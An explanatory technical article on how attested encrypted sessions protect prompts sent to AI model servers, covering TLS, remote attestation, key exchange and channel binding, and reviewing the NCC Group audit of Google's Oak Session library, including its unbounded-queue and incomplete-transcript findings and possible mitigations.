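# Security of attested encrypted sessions between clients and AI model servers

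## What an attested session is and what it has to guarantee

An attested session is an encrypted connection in which the client, before sending anything private, checks a hardware-signed statement about the machine and software at the other end. Companies that run AI models in data centres use such sessions to receive private data that they should not be able to read. Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing are two examples. The technique combines two older ones: Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind every "https" address, which provides an encrypted channel to a named server, and remote attestation, which provides the signed statement. Most of the difficulty is in combining them, because the channel and the statement can both be valid but belong to different machines.

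### Why TLS alone does not keep a prompt from the operator

Suppose someone types a question about a medical symptom into a phone app, and the model that answers it runs on a server in a data centre. The phone opens a TLS connection. The server sends a certificate containing its hostname and public key, signed by a certification authority, and proves that it holds the matching private key. The phone and server agree on fresh encryption keys, and the phone encrypts the prompt so that anyone listening on the Wi-Fi network gets ciphertext instead of the question.

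The operator of a model server can read the prompts that clients send to it over TLS. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the July 2026 text of the standard, defines confidentiality to mean that data "is only visible to the endpoints", and the operator's server is an endpoint. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's password, can switch on request logging there or read the server's memory from the hypervisor, the program that runs several virtual machines on one physical computer. In a large service, the TLS connection may end before it reaches the machine that holds the model. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* that requests may cross gateways and load balancers on the way, and a gateway that ends the TLS connection decrypts whatever comes through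 it.

The certificate links a public key to a hostname but contains nothing about the software running on the server, so a client can't use it to check that software. A compromised server can keep presenting a valid certificate, and clients will keep trusting it, as Mihalcea (2026) notes in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocol standards.

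### The protected machine and its signed statement

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. Older TEEs such as Intel SGX isolate one component of an application, called an enclave, so developers have to split their programs in two. A confidential virtual machine puts a whole operating system and its applications inside the TEE, so existing software, including model servers, can run there with little change. Gu and colleagues list AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX, Arm CCA and Hygon CSV as hardware designs that support confidential virtual machines.

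An operator could advertise a TEE and run an ordinary server, and a phone connecting to it could not detect the difference without proof from the hardware. Remote attestation is the procedure for getting that proof. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines three main roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier compares that evidence with reference values under a policy, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to go ahead. One entity may hold several roles. For example, a phone app can be both verifier and relying party.

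The evidence consists largely of measurements, which are typically hashes (short fingerprints) of code, taken before that code runs. Birkholz and colleagues describe layered measurement, in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application. Each layer must be unable to alter the record made by the layer beneath it. Changing one byte of a measured program changes its hash, and the phone can compare the hashes with published values for software that outsiders have been able to inspect.

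The attestation key, a private key rooted in the hardware, then signs the result. On Intel SGX a special "quoting enclave" does the signing, as *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) explains. Sardar (2025), in *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing*, writes out what the signature covers in one draft protocol (the sign ∥ means "joined end to end"):

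evidence = sign(attestation key, nonce ∥ report data ∥ device status)

report data = hash(session public key)

The client sends a nonce, a random value used only once, to prove that the answer is new. Report data is a short field that the software inside the TEE fills in and the hardware does not interpret. A valid signature therefore shows only that software with these measurements, running on this platform, supplied this value for the evidence. Whether the value is the hash of a key that never leaves the TEE depends on the code, so one signature has to cover both the measurements and the report data.

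Evidence can also go out of date. Mihalcea warns that it reflects the machine's state when the hardware signed it, and that the signature stays valid even if the configuration changes a minute later. Nor does checking a program's hash reveal whether the program has a security hole.

### Agreeing on a key in public

Attestation evidence identifies a machine but does not encrypt the session. To encrypt it, the client and server need a shared secret that no eavesdropper knows, which they usually establish with a Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

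Both sides start from a public prime number and a public base. In this example the prime is 23 and the base is 5; real systems use primes hundreds of digits long, or points on an elliptic curve. The phone picks a secret exponent, 6, and sends the remainder of 5⁶ divided by 23, which is 8. The server picks 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17. The phone then raises 17 to the power 6 and gets remainder 12. The server raises 8 to the power 7 and also gets 12, because both have computed the remainder of 5⁴². A listener has seen 23, 5, 8 and 17, and would have to recover one of the exponents to get 12. Trial and error does this quickly with numbers this small, but no one knows a practical way to do it at real sizes on ordinary computers.

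An attacker who can alter messages as well as read them can easily defeat this. The attacker picks the exponent 13, computes 21, and sends 21 to each side in place of the other's number. The phone then computes the secret 18, and the server computes 10. The attacker can compute both secrets, so it decrypts each message, reads it, and encrypts it again for the other side. Neither side can detect the substitution from the numbers it receives.

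The two records of the conversation differ, though. The phone sent 8 and received 21, while the server received 21 and sent 17. If the server hashes its record and signs the hash, the phone can check the signature against the hash of its own record, and the check fails. Without the server's signing key, the attacker cannot make a signature that matches the phone's record. This ordered record is called the transcript, and software usually keeps it as a running hash.

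### From the transcript to the keys, in TLS 1.3 and in Noise

TLS 1.3 hashes the concatenated handshake messages, so Transcript-Hash(M₁, …, Mₙ) = Hash(M₁ ∥ … ∥ Mₙ). The phone's first message, ClientHello, carries a random value, the cryptographic options it will accept and its Diffie-Hellman number, or "key share". The server replies with ServerHello, which carries its own random value, its choice of options and its key share. All later messages are encrypted. The server sends its remaining settings, its certificate, and then CertificateVerify, a signature over the transcript hash up to and including the certificate. The last message of this group, Finished, contains a keyed checksum over the transcript and confirms that the server has computed the same secret as the phone. Because the transcript includes the options the phone offered, an attacker who deletes the strongest cipher from the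 offer changes the hash, and the handshake fails.

TLS also uses the transcript to derive its keys. It applies a derivation function called HKDF in stages, combining a secret, a label and a transcript hash into a new secret.

| Secret | Messages hashed into it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Early exporter secret | ClientHello | Values for other protocols before the handshake ends |
| Handshake traffic secrets | ClientHello to ServerHello | Encrypting the rest of the handshake |
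| Application traffic secrets | ClientHello to the server's Finished | Encrypting the prompt and the answer |
| Exporter secret | ClientHello to the server's Finished | Values unique to this connection, for other protocols |

All of these secrets except the early exporter secret also depend on the Diffie-Hellman result. When the client and server share no key from an earlier connection, the early exporter secret is derived from a string of zeros and a ClientHello that anyone on the path can read, so it isn't secret. An exporter is the function another protocol uses to obtain a value from one of the two exporter secrets.

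Noise is a smaller alternative, a framework for building handshakes without certificates. In its simplest pattern, the client sends a fresh public key, the server sends one back, and both perform Diffie-Hellman. Each side keeps two running values, a handshake hash *h* and a chaining key *ck*. The hash absorbs everything the parties send, by the rule *h* = Hash(*h* ∥ new data), and the chaining key absorbs each Diffie-Hellman result. At the end, HKDF derives two encryption keys from *ck*, one for each direction.

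TLS uses the handshake transcript to derive the application keys, while Noise derives its final keys from *ck*, and hence from the Diffie-Hellman results. Noise uses *h* to check the encrypted parts of the handshake, which fail to decrypt if the two sides hold different values of *h*. The simplest pattern authenticates neither side, so an attacker in the middle can complete two separate handshakes with different values of *h*. The TEE therefore has to sign *h* to tie evidence to a Noise session.

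Petrov and Naliuka describe that arrangement for Google's Project Oak in *Attested Noise Protocol for Low-TCB Trusted Execution Environments*. The evidence contains a "binding key", and the TEE signs the handshake hash with it. They wanted as little code as possible inside the TEE. Their Noise implementation has about 900 lines and the attestation layer about 2,500, compared with 1.6 million for the TLS library BoringSSL, though they concede that the comparison isn't fair.

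### The chain a client relies on

A client checks an attested session in steps, starting from one public key it already has and ending with the keys that will encrypt the prompt.

The chain of trust begins with the hardware vendor's root key, whose public half typically ships with the client software. The vendor uses this key to certify the attestation keys of its genuine processors. Sardar compares this to ordinary TLS, with the manufacturer replacing the certification authority as the party that everything else depends on. Without a root key to check against, clients could not detect a dishonest operator who generated an attestation key on a laptop and signed evidence for a TEE that does not exist.

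The client uses the root key to verify the signatures on the evidence, and then it has to compare the measurements in the evidence with the ones it expects. If every signature is valid but the client skips that comparison, it may connect to a genuine TEE, on a genuine AMD processor, running a program that the operator wrote to log prompts.

To link the evidence to the session signing key, the TEE generates the key pair internally and puts a hash of the public key in the report data. If that field is empty, the evidence describes a real machine but doesn't show that the client is connected to it, so anyone with a copy can present it on their own connection. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, the paper that introduced the RA-TLS design, calls it crucial to bind the key to the enclave instance, because otherwise an impostor can masquerade as the enclave.

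Next, the TEE has to sign the transcript of this particular handshake with the private half of the session signing key. The evidence and the public half are not secret, so the attacker with the exponent 13 could forward both unchanged, and presenting them doesn't prove who is at the other end. If the TEE signed only a nonce, the attacker could forward the nonce to the TEE as well and obtain the signature.

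A signature authenticates the Diffie-Hellman numbers but doesn't hide anything, so the shared secret is only as private as the server's exponent. The TEE must generate the exponent and never release it. If a server reuses an exponent, a single leak exposes every connection that used it. Rescorla's revision of TLS 1.3 now forbids reusing key shares between connections.

The chain ends at the application keys, and the prompt must be encrypted with keys that only the client and the TEE hold. Gu and colleagues describe two layouts that achieve this. In one, the forwarding machines pass TLS traffic along without decrypting it, and the connection ends inside the confidential virtual machine. In the other, a gateway ends the outer TLS connection, but the prompt has a second layer of encryption that only the TEE can decrypt. If a service uses the gateway without the second layer, the whole chain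 can pass verification even though the gateway can read the prompt.

### Three moments for sending the evidence

A client can receive evidence before the handshake, during it or after it. The moment determines what the evidence can cover.

If the evidence arrives before the handshake, the client learns in advance that a certain public key belongs to a certain TEE, and connecting takes no extra time. But the evidence cannot refer to a connection that does not exist yet. RA-TLS does not fit neatly into one category. As *PRA-TLS* (2026) explains, it embeds the SGX report in an extension field of a standard certificate, so the evidence travels inside the handshake. But the enclave may have made that certificate hours earlier, so Gu and colleagues class the binding as "periodic", meaning that the operator's policy determines when it is renewed.

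In intra-handshake attestation proper, the client sends a nonce with its ClientHello, and the TEE returns new evidence among the server's handshake messages. This saves time because no separate exchange has to follow the handshake. Reddy (2026) drafts such a protocol in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) carries the evidence in a custom encrypted extension instead of a certificate field.

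The drawback of sending evidence in the handshake is that the evidence becomes part of the transcript, so it cannot contain a hash of what comes after it. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) distinguishes three levels of binding: to the Diffie-Hellman secret, to the client's handshake traffic secret, and to the client's application traffic secret. Each level implies the ones before it. Evidence sent during the handshake can reach the second level at most, and at that point the server has not yet authenticated itself. Only the third level binds the evidence to the keys that will encrypt the prompt.

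Post-handshake attestation can reach that third level because the complete transcript exists by then. In the version Sardar outlined in 2025, the client sends a request over the finished connection, and the TEE ties its evidence to that request and to an exporter value. The client can repeat the request later, which suits long connections. This approach requires another exchange of messages, and the client must hold the prompt back until the check has passed. TLSLatch, a system by Gu and colleagues, enforces that wait with a gate on the client's outgoing traffic.

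The IETF has set up a working group, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, to standardise one method for attested sessions. Its charter requires the method to support fresh evidence for each connection and rules out any change to existing TLS messages or the key schedule.

### What the attacker can do, and what must hold anyway

The threat model for TLS includes an attacker who completely controls the network and can read, delay, drop, copy, reorder and invent messages. For attested sessions, the attacker also controls the host, and may be the operator or someone who has broken into the operator's systems. This attacker can start and stop virtual machines, direct traffic anywhere, and rent a separate TEE to run the same approved software. Gu and colleagues add that the attacker may hold the service's certificate key, since intruders can steal credentials without touching the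 protected machine.

By assumption, the attacker cannot read or change memory inside the TEE or forge evidence. This is generous, since Sardar and colleagues list seven recent attacks on TEE hardware, including BadRAM, TDXdown and TEE.fail. Five have official severity ratings, between 2.5 and 5.9 out of 10, and the other two have no entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Sardar's 2025 analysis drops part of the assumption by allowing the attestation key to leak, which the Foreshadow attack on Intel SGX once made possible. The assumption is still useful for studying protocols, because any prompt that leaks while it holds must have leaked through the protocol or the software around it.

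Customers of a public cloud also depend on the provider for more than the phrase "confidential computing" suggests. Sardar names availability, the machine's identifier and its physical location, for which the provider is the only source. Customers also depend on the provider for boot firmware. In July 2025, Sardar credited only Amazon, among Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with virtual-machine firmware that is open source and that outsiders can rebuild.

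Gu and colleagues define failure as a case in which the client accepts a receiver and sends its secret request, and the adversary recovers the request in plain text. Preventing this requires several properties, and the service needs one more to be usable.

An attested session can realistically guarantee availability only in a limited sense. No protocol can stop an operator from shutting down the server, but a stranger with an ordinary network connection should not be able to make an endpoint use memory or computation without limit. The early part of a handshake is exposed to this attack because the server must store and process messages from a client it knows nothing about.

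Freshness means that the TEE produced the evidence for this exchange. Without it, an attacker can record good evidence and replay it after the machine's state has changed. A nonce gives freshness only if the client chooses it and checks that the evidence contains it.

The evidence also has to come from the right machine. If two data centres run identical software on identical processors, their measurements will match. Sardar observes that measurements normally leave out the hostname, so a client that relies on them alone can connect to the wrong data centre without noticing. Under Mihalcea's draft, evidence should be bound to the identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine, and attestation should supplement, and never replace, ordinary server authentication.

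Attestation evidence must come from the right machine and belong to the right session, because evidence from the right machine can still belong to someone else's connection. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* calls the remedy channel binding, which assures that the party on the channel is the party that underwent attestation. Sardar and colleagues state the condition formally: if the client uses evidence *ev* in a session with secret *x*, and the server uses the same *ev* in a session with secret *y*, then *x* = *y*.

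Finally, both sides must agree on the options. Attestation adds options beyond the usual list of ciphers, because Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM each have their own evidence format and some endpoints support none. Mihalcea wants this negotiation to be secure, with a "graceful fallback" for endpoints without attestation. The fallback is dangerous for a phone about to send a medical question. If an attacker can make a TEE look like a server that never supported attestation, and the client continues anyway, the session is ordinary TLS and the operator can read the prompt.

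## Google's Oak Session library: memory exhaustion by queued and early messages

Private AI Compute is Google's service for phone features that need a larger AI model than a phone can run. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) announced it on 11 November 2025. According to Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the service can handle sound from the user's surroundings, end-to-end encrypted messages and whatever is on the screen. Phones connect to it through Oak Session, an open-source library from Google's Project Oak. In 2025, auditors found two ways to make a program that uses this library run out of memory. One works before the two sides have agreed on any encryption keys.

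### The route of a request

Suppose a phone asks for a summary of a long conversation. The request first goes to a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, which hides the phone's IP address from Google. The relay has the phone's address but cannot decrypt the request, which it forwards to Google's servers for decryption.

The request next reaches the frontend, a server program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD SEV-SNP hardware. The frontend decrypts the request and forwards it to an orchestration server, which chooses the machine that will run the model. That machine uses Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for AI. The answer goes back to the orchestration server and then to a group of servers that Google calls AI Safety Modules, which check it against company policy and look for copyrighted text. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues,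 2025), the public report of an audit by the security company NCC Group, describes this route.

Google has built what it calls a hardened TPU platform instead of running the TPUs inside a standard TEE. Nobody can open a command shell on this platform, and Google considers its protection comparable to a TEE's.

Oak Session encrypts traffic between the phone and the frontend. Behind the frontend, Google's servers communicate over Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS), an in-house protocol that does much the same job as TLS. Gonzalez and Kolga (2025) explain in *Don't Trust, Verify* that Oak Session adds a second layer of encryption for services whose load balancers decrypt the outer TLS connection.

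In the 2025 design, the servers discard a user's data when the session ends. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google intends to partly change this by adding server-side memory, so that an assistant can keep its knowledge of a user across devices.

### Keystore and Borg Prime

The client in an attested session usually checks the evidence itself. A phone using Private AI Compute instead has a public key built into its software and relies on two Google services to ensure that only approved servers can use the matching private key.

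Keystore holds the private key and performs operations with it for other programs. Borg Prime is the central scheduler for all tasks in Google's network. The frontend sends its evidence to Borg Prime, which checks it and returns a signed token that expires. The frontend then presents the token to Keystore, which uses the private key on the frontend's behalf. When the server shows that it can use the key, the phone takes this as a sign that Borg Prime has approved the server's hardware and software.

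Anderson and colleagues write that Keystore decrypts the phone's data for the frontend. But their technical notes describe a Noise NN handshake, the simplest pattern, in which both sides use only fresh keys. A long-lived key could sign such a handshake but couldn't decrypt anything sent after it. Google's brief is more consistent with a key used for signing, since it requires servers only to demonstrate control over the key.

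The internal servers also depend on Borg Prime. Each one makes a key pair when it starts and obtains a token for the public key. ALTS uses these keys to authenticate both ends of every connection.

With this arrangement, the phone has to trust Google's verdict on the evidence. Google as an organisation could have Borg Prime issue a token to an altered frontend that copied every request elsewhere, and the phone could not detect the change. Anderson and colleagues accept this as unavoidable, because Google also builds the TPUs and could add a hidden channel to the chips. They conclude that the design meets its aim of protecting users well against rogue employees.

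Their argument is only partly convincing. If the phone checked AMD's signature itself and compared the measurements with published values, a dishonest Google would have to tamper with hardware or publish the measurements of the altered program, and either would be harder to hide than a false token. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the evidence. At the time of the audit, verifying the running software required internal access to Google's systems.

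### The 2025 audit

Google hired NCC Group for the work. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). They spent 21 person-days on the architecture in April and May. Between June and September, they spent 20 person-days on Oak Session and the encryption between servers, and 44 on the relay, the frontend's code, the log of approved programs and the rules for outgoing traffic. They spent the remaining 15 on the public report.

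The consultants reviewed Oak Session's source code at a single commit, e172cbb6. The scope excluded AMD's platform and the phone apps, so the audit gives no assurance that a phone app uses the library correctly. The consultants also did not review the implementation of ALTS. They had to rely on Google for some claims. For example, Google crashed three programs while the consultants watched by screen share, to show that a crashing server saves no copy of its memory.

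They reported eleven findings:

| Finding | ID | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Session message queues have no maximum length | 73W | Medium |
| Attestation requests and responses have no maximum size | K6T | Medium |
| Timing can reveal which user sent a request | D9U | Medium |
| Some functions have incorrect documentation and may behave unexpectedly | 92F | Low |
| Oak Session does not keep a full transcript | DR3 | Low |
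| The check on Android phones' keys is fragile | UHL | Low |
| A malicious app can use up a phone's certificate quota | LTM | Low |
| Google and a relay company could identify users together | QPV | Informational |
| Manufacturers' certificates could allow abuse or lock users out | HQC | Informational |
| Device attestation relies on data that is at risk on the phone | 6UU | Informational |
| Crash debugging exposes program output | RGL | Informational |

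The report's executive summary rates the denial-of-service risk Low overall, but its table rates both memory findings Medium. The discrepancy may have arisen because the summary discusses these findings together with the certificate-quota attack, which the table rates Low. Medium fits the report's definitions better, since they class denying access to a system as a medium impact. Neither memory finding threatens privacy directly, because an attacker who fills the server's memory learns nothing about anyone's prompt.

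The timing finding does concern privacy. If only one phone authenticates during a period and one request arrives shortly afterwards, Google could match the request to the phone despite the relay. Google answers that the service has many users at once, which makes such matches difficult. This is a reasonable defence at busy times, but it depends on the amount of traffic, which the protocol does not control.

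### The two memory findings

An Oak Session connection goes through three phases. In the attestation phase, the two sides exchange evidence without encryption. In the handshake phase, they run Noise, and the binding key signs the handshake hash. In the open phase, they exchange encrypted application data.

The library tracks the phase with state machines, pieces of code that accept only certain messages at each point. The consultants tried to force these into an unsafe state and found no way to, provided the application had configured the library securely. They noticed that the function for verifying bindings returns success when there is no successful attestation result to check. That should not happen in normal use, but they recommended that the function fail instead. They also found that a server configured with KN, an unfinished Noise pattern, would crash on receiving a handshake message.

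Programs often process messages more slowly than the network delivers them, so a library holds the surplus in a queue. Oak Session put no limit on the length of its queues (finding "Unbounded Session Message Queues"). An attacker could exhaust memory by sending many messages, or by making the other side send them.

To exploit outgoing messages, an attacker could send many short requests that produce long answers and then stop reading, so that the answers pile up on the server. CometD, a messaging system for web applications, had a flaw of this kind in its acknowledgement feature, which keeps each message on the server until the client confirms receipt. Corgea's *Acknowledgement extension out of memory* describes how a client could send the same confirmation number every time, so that the server never cleared its queue. One such client could bring down the server. Cosimo (2025) had asked the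 project's mailing list about a similar danger in *Heap memory usage of org.cometd.server.ServerSessionImpl instances*, after rare failures in which a server ran out of memory and failed completely.

"No Limit on Attestation Data Request and Response" concerns messages that arrive early. A server has to receive evidence before it can check whether the evidence is genuine, so an attacker can start an Oak Session connection and send meaningless bytes instead. The bytes don't need a valid signature, because the server has not reached the signature check. They also don't need to decrypt correctly, because the two sides have not yet performed a Diffie-Hellman exchange and share no key. If the attacker keeps sending, the server runs out of memory while waiting for the message to end.

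Noise limits each of its messages to 65,535 bytes, but the attestation data is sent before the Noise handshake, so the limit does not apply to it. Clients are also vulnerable. A hostile machine could answer a phone's attestation request with an enormous response, and a phone has far less memory than a server.

The handshake alone does little to stop an attacker, because the NN pattern lets anyone complete it. In Private AI Compute, the frontend also checks the state of the phone and the integrity of the app, so an attacker probably needs a phone that passes this check to flood the frontend in the open phase. Flooding it with attestation data does not require such a phone, because this happens before the check finishes.

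Oak Session already avoids exhausting an attestation service's request limit, because it uses one piece of evidence for many connections and has the binding key sign each handshake. Gonzalez and Kolga note that Google Cloud's attestation service allows each project five requests per second by default. If every connection needed new evidence, an attacker could exceed that limit by opening six connections a second. Flashbots' *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* describes the same bottleneck in another system, where attestation requests pile up when a client opens many connections at once.

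### Limits on size, number and time

Suppose a server has 64 GB of memory for messages, and an attacker sends 125 MB per second, the full capacity of a one-gigabit connection. If the server has no limit and keeps everything, it runs out of memory in 64,000 ÷ 125 = 512 seconds, or about eight and a half minutes.

If the server keeps at most 16 messages of 64 KB for each connection, one connection can occupy at most 1,024 KB, and 10,000 connections can occupy about 10 GB, however long the attacker keeps sending. An attacker with 62,500 connections would still fill the 64 GB, so the server also needs to limit the number of connections.

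The server must apply a size limit before it stores the data. In June 2026, *fix(azure): bound attestation evidence payload size* (samlaf, 2026) added a 128 KiB limit to an attested-TLS library that had a weakness similar to Oak Session's. The library now rejects larger evidence before parsing it, but samlaf realised that this was not enough, because the network code may already have put the whole message in memory by then. TLS connections were safer because the underlying TLS library already capped certificates at 64 KiB. Another part of the code fetched evidence over HTTP and still read the entire response without a limit.

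A limit on the size of each message can also fail if the program joins messages together. SecureLayer7 (2026) describes a flaw in http4s-blaze, a web server that let senders split a long message into fragments. The server limited the size of each fragment but not their total, so an endless series of small fragments could exhaust its memory. The repair checks the running total before adding the next fragment. Dividing Oak Session's attestation data into 64 KB pieces would likewise not help unless the library also limited their total size.

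A server also needs to limit the number of sessions, even if each session uses little memory. Spring's *Unbounded persistent session allocation via repeated initialize requests* (2026) describes a server component for connecting AI models to tools. The component kept a session for every client that asked for one and by default did not require clients to authenticate. An attacker could exhaust the server's memory by repeating the opening request.

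OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, had a milder version of the early-message problem. A TLS handshake message starts with a four-byte header that includes the message's length, and older OpenSSL versions reserved memory for the full declared length as soon as they read the header. Security researchers at Okta sent 11 bytes that declared a message of about 128 KB, and OpenSSL reserved that much memory although the rest of the message never arrived. According to OpenSSL's *On the "HollowByte" denial-of-service report* (2026), the library now enlarges the buffer as data arrives, by no more than 16 KB at a time. In a test with the web server nginx, this change reduced peak memory for each worker process from about 102 MB to 53 MB.

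OpenSSL did not class this as a vulnerability, because it had always rejected handshake messages above roughly 128 KiB. It did assign a vulnerability number to another flaw from the same period, which let memory grow without limit and which no application setting could prevent. The Oak Session flaws also let memory grow without limit, but an application could protect itself by limiting message sizes in its own network code. The danger therefore depends partly on the application that uses the library.

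Back-pressure enforces a queue limit without discarding messages. When the queue is full, the program stops reading from the connection. The operating system's buffer fills up, and TCP makes the sender wait, so the surplus stays in the sender's memory. Reth, a program that runs an Ethereum node, uses this method. Once it has queued more than four large responses for another node, it sends those before reading further requests. With a limit of about 2 MB per response, this keeps the outgoing data for each session near 10 MB. That amount has to suit the number of connections, because 10,000 sessions of 10 MB would need 100 GB on the invented server.

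Back-pressure in Oak Session would require the library to report a full queue and the application to stop reading in response. The two sides can deadlock if both have full outgoing queues and each stops reading until the other catches up. A timeout resolves this by closing a connection that makes no progress.

Timeouts also deal with clients that hold a connection open and send almost nothing. OpenSSL attributes the server outages in Okta's report to such stalled connections, which used up worker processes before memory ran out. In the invented example, an attacker could open 10,000 connections once and leave them open if the server had no timeout. If the server closed each connection after ten seconds, the attacker would have to open 1,000 new ones every second to keep 10,000 occupied. The timeout can't be too short, however, because it would also cut off honest users on slow mobile networks.

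### Choosing which senders to serve

Limits protect the server's memory, but an attacker can still occupy every connection the limits allow. The server then has to turn away honest users. To avoid this, it needs a way to tell them from the attacker before it commits resources.

One method is to make the sender prove its network address. The server answers the first message with a cookie, a keyed hash of the sender's address, and stores nothing until the sender returns it. An attacker who forged the address never receives the cookie. TLS 1.3 includes this option, but it would do little for Private AI Compute, where traffic reaches Google from the relay's addresses. OpenSSL recommends limiting connections from each address, but Google would then have to restrict thousands of honest users along with the attacker, because they all appear to come from Cloudflare or Fastly.

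The server could instead require the client to solve a puzzle first. It sends a random value, and the client searches for a number that, hashed together with the value, gives a result starting with, say, 20 zero bits. This takes about a million attempts on average, while the server needs only one hash to check the answer. Suppose a phone can try a million numbers per second and an attacker's computers can try 100 million. The phone waits about a second for each connection, and the attacker can still open about 100 connections per second. The puzzle is therefore a fairly weak defence, and it delays every honest user and uses their battery. It would also still need a size limit, because without one an attacker could solve a single puzzle and then send unlimited attestation data.

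A monetary cost may not deter an attacker either. Immunefi's *checkpoint witness accumulation can trigger oom in nitro prover* describes a blockchain program in a TEE that collects data from 512 blocks. In its most extreme calculation, an attacker would pay about $105 in fees to make the program accumulate 2.2 to 3.9 GB, although the submission describes that level as unlikely in practice.

Google uses anonymous tokens to limit each device's use without revealing which device sent a request. A phone first proves to a separate issuing server that it is genuine, using a certificate that the manufacturer installed. The server checks that the phone has not made too many requests, then signs a token without seeing it, which is called a "blind" signature.

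The method relies on RSA signatures. In an example with small numbers, the public key is 55 and 3, and the issuing server's secret exponent is 27. The phone wants a signature on the token 2. It picks a random number, 7, and computes 2 × 7³, which leaves remainder 26 when divided by 55. The server receives only 26, raises it to the power 27, and returns the remainder, 16. The phone removes its random factor by multiplying 16 by 8, because 7 × 8 leaves remainder 1, and gets remainder 18. Anyone can verify this signature by checking that 18³ leaves remainder 2, the token. Real systems use far larger numbers and pad the token before signing. When the phone later presents the token and its signature, the issuing server cannot match them to the 26 it received.

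The phone presents a token to the relay before the relay forwards its traffic. It then presents another to Google's server, using a nonce that the server returned for the Noise session. Attestation data precedes the Noise handshake, so this second token appears to come too late to screen it. The relay's check would therefore be what stops clients without a valid token from sending attestation data to the server. An application that uses Oak Session without such a relay lacks this protection.

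The tokens also create a new way to deny service to one user. A malicious app can make a phone's built-in certificate generate many certificate chains. The issuing server may then classify the phone as abusive and refuse it new tokens, even though the owner has done nothing unusual. Anderson and colleagues note that other controls at Google may already deal with this certificate-quota finding. A separate quota for each app might limit the damage to the malicious app, if the phone could reliably identify which app made each request.

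An attacker who stole a manufacturer's signing certificate could avoid the quota by inventing as many devices as needed. Google could revoke the certificate, but it would then reject the manufacturer's genuine phones too.

### Google's reply

Google acknowledged both memory findings in the published report and wrote that they "are being actively addressed". Anderson and colleagues understood that mitigations were under development, but their table lists every finding as "Reported". It is unclear from these documents whether Google has since added the missing limits to Oak Session.

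Google's service has other protection in the meantime, including the relay's tokens and the company's general defences against traffic floods. Smaller developers who use the library may have neither. Since the source code is public, they can check whether their version limits its queues and attestation messages, and set limits in their own network code if it doesn't.

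## Google's Oak Session library: the incomplete transcript

The auditors who found Oak Session's memory problems also found that the library does not keep a complete record of the messages that set up a session. If an attacker alters a message that is missing from the record, both sides can still finish with matching keys and valid signatures, and neither notices the change.

### How Oak Session ties evidence to a handshake

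Private AI Compute uses the Noise NN pattern, whose keys last for only one session. An intruder who records the traffic and later breaks into the server can't decrypt the recording, because the keys no longer exist. The pattern authenticates neither side, so each side that attests signs the handshake hash *h* with the binding key named in its evidence.

The slides by Petrov and Naliuka include a version in which both sides attest. With a phone as the client, the messages look like this:

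| Step | Sender | Message | Included in *h*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone | Attestation request, with the phone's evidence and binding key | No |
| 2 | Server | Attestation response, with the server's evidence and binding key | No |
| 3 | Phone | New Diffie-Hellman public key | Yes |
| 4 | Server | New Diffie-Hellman public key | Yes |
| 4 | Server | Signature over *h* | No |
| 5 | Phone | Signature over *h* | No |
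| 6 | Both | Encrypted data | No |

In step 4, the phone verifies the server's signature with the binding key it received in step 2, and the check fails if an attacker has substituted Diffie-Hellman numbers. The signature also covers a usage string that labels the signature's purpose, so an attacker can't reuse a signature that the same key made for something else.

Gonzalez and Kolga list five checks for a client that connects to a server on Google Cloud, where the evidence is a token from Google's attestation service. The client verifies the token's signature and expiry date, and compares the binding key with a fingerprint in the token. It then uses the binding key to verify the signature over *h*. Finally, it compares the platform's settings and the identity of the program with the values it expects.

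In their talk for Google DeepMind, the designers said that ideally they would run attestation after the handshake and have it cover the handshake's data. They decided against this because attestation takes substantial resources and some kinds of it cannot include arbitrary data. Making attestation a separate step also let them use Noise unmodified and keep its formal security proofs. But those proofs cover only the Noise messages, and Oak Session sends other messages before them.

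### What the hash leaves out

Anderson and colleagues named their finding "Lack of Full Protocol Transcript" and wrote that it "may result in various protocol attacks". They rated the overall risk Low and the exploitability undetermined, although their report's scale has only high, medium and low. They advised Google to have Oak Session record and verify a complete transcript. Their public report doesn't list the messages missing from the transcript or show a sequence of messages that ends in harm.

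The last column of the table above is therefore an inference from open code. *PrivateAI*, a component of Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome, connects to Private AI Compute. An early version, from Chromium (2025), sends an attestation request, checks the response and only then starts the Noise handshake. Separate software objects handle attestation and the handshake. The visible part of Chromium's Noise code adds public keys and ciphertexts to *h*, but not the attestation messages. The audit report also prints some of Oak Session's code, which checks each binding against the hash the Noise handshake produces.

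If this reading is right, the signature over *h* protects the attestation phase only indirectly. An attacker can't replace the server's binding key, because the signature would no longer verify. The hardware's signature protects the contents of the evidence. Neither signature protects the other parts of the exchange, which could include a list of acceptable attestation types or the choice of which evidence to send. A 2025 test in Chromium shows that the attestation request has fields for "assertions" and "endorsed evidence", so a request can carry its own content.

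Someone listening on a Wi-Fi network usually couldn't edit these messages, because the outer TLS connection protects them. A load balancer that decrypts that connection could edit them, because Oak Session's own encryption starts only after the attestation phase.

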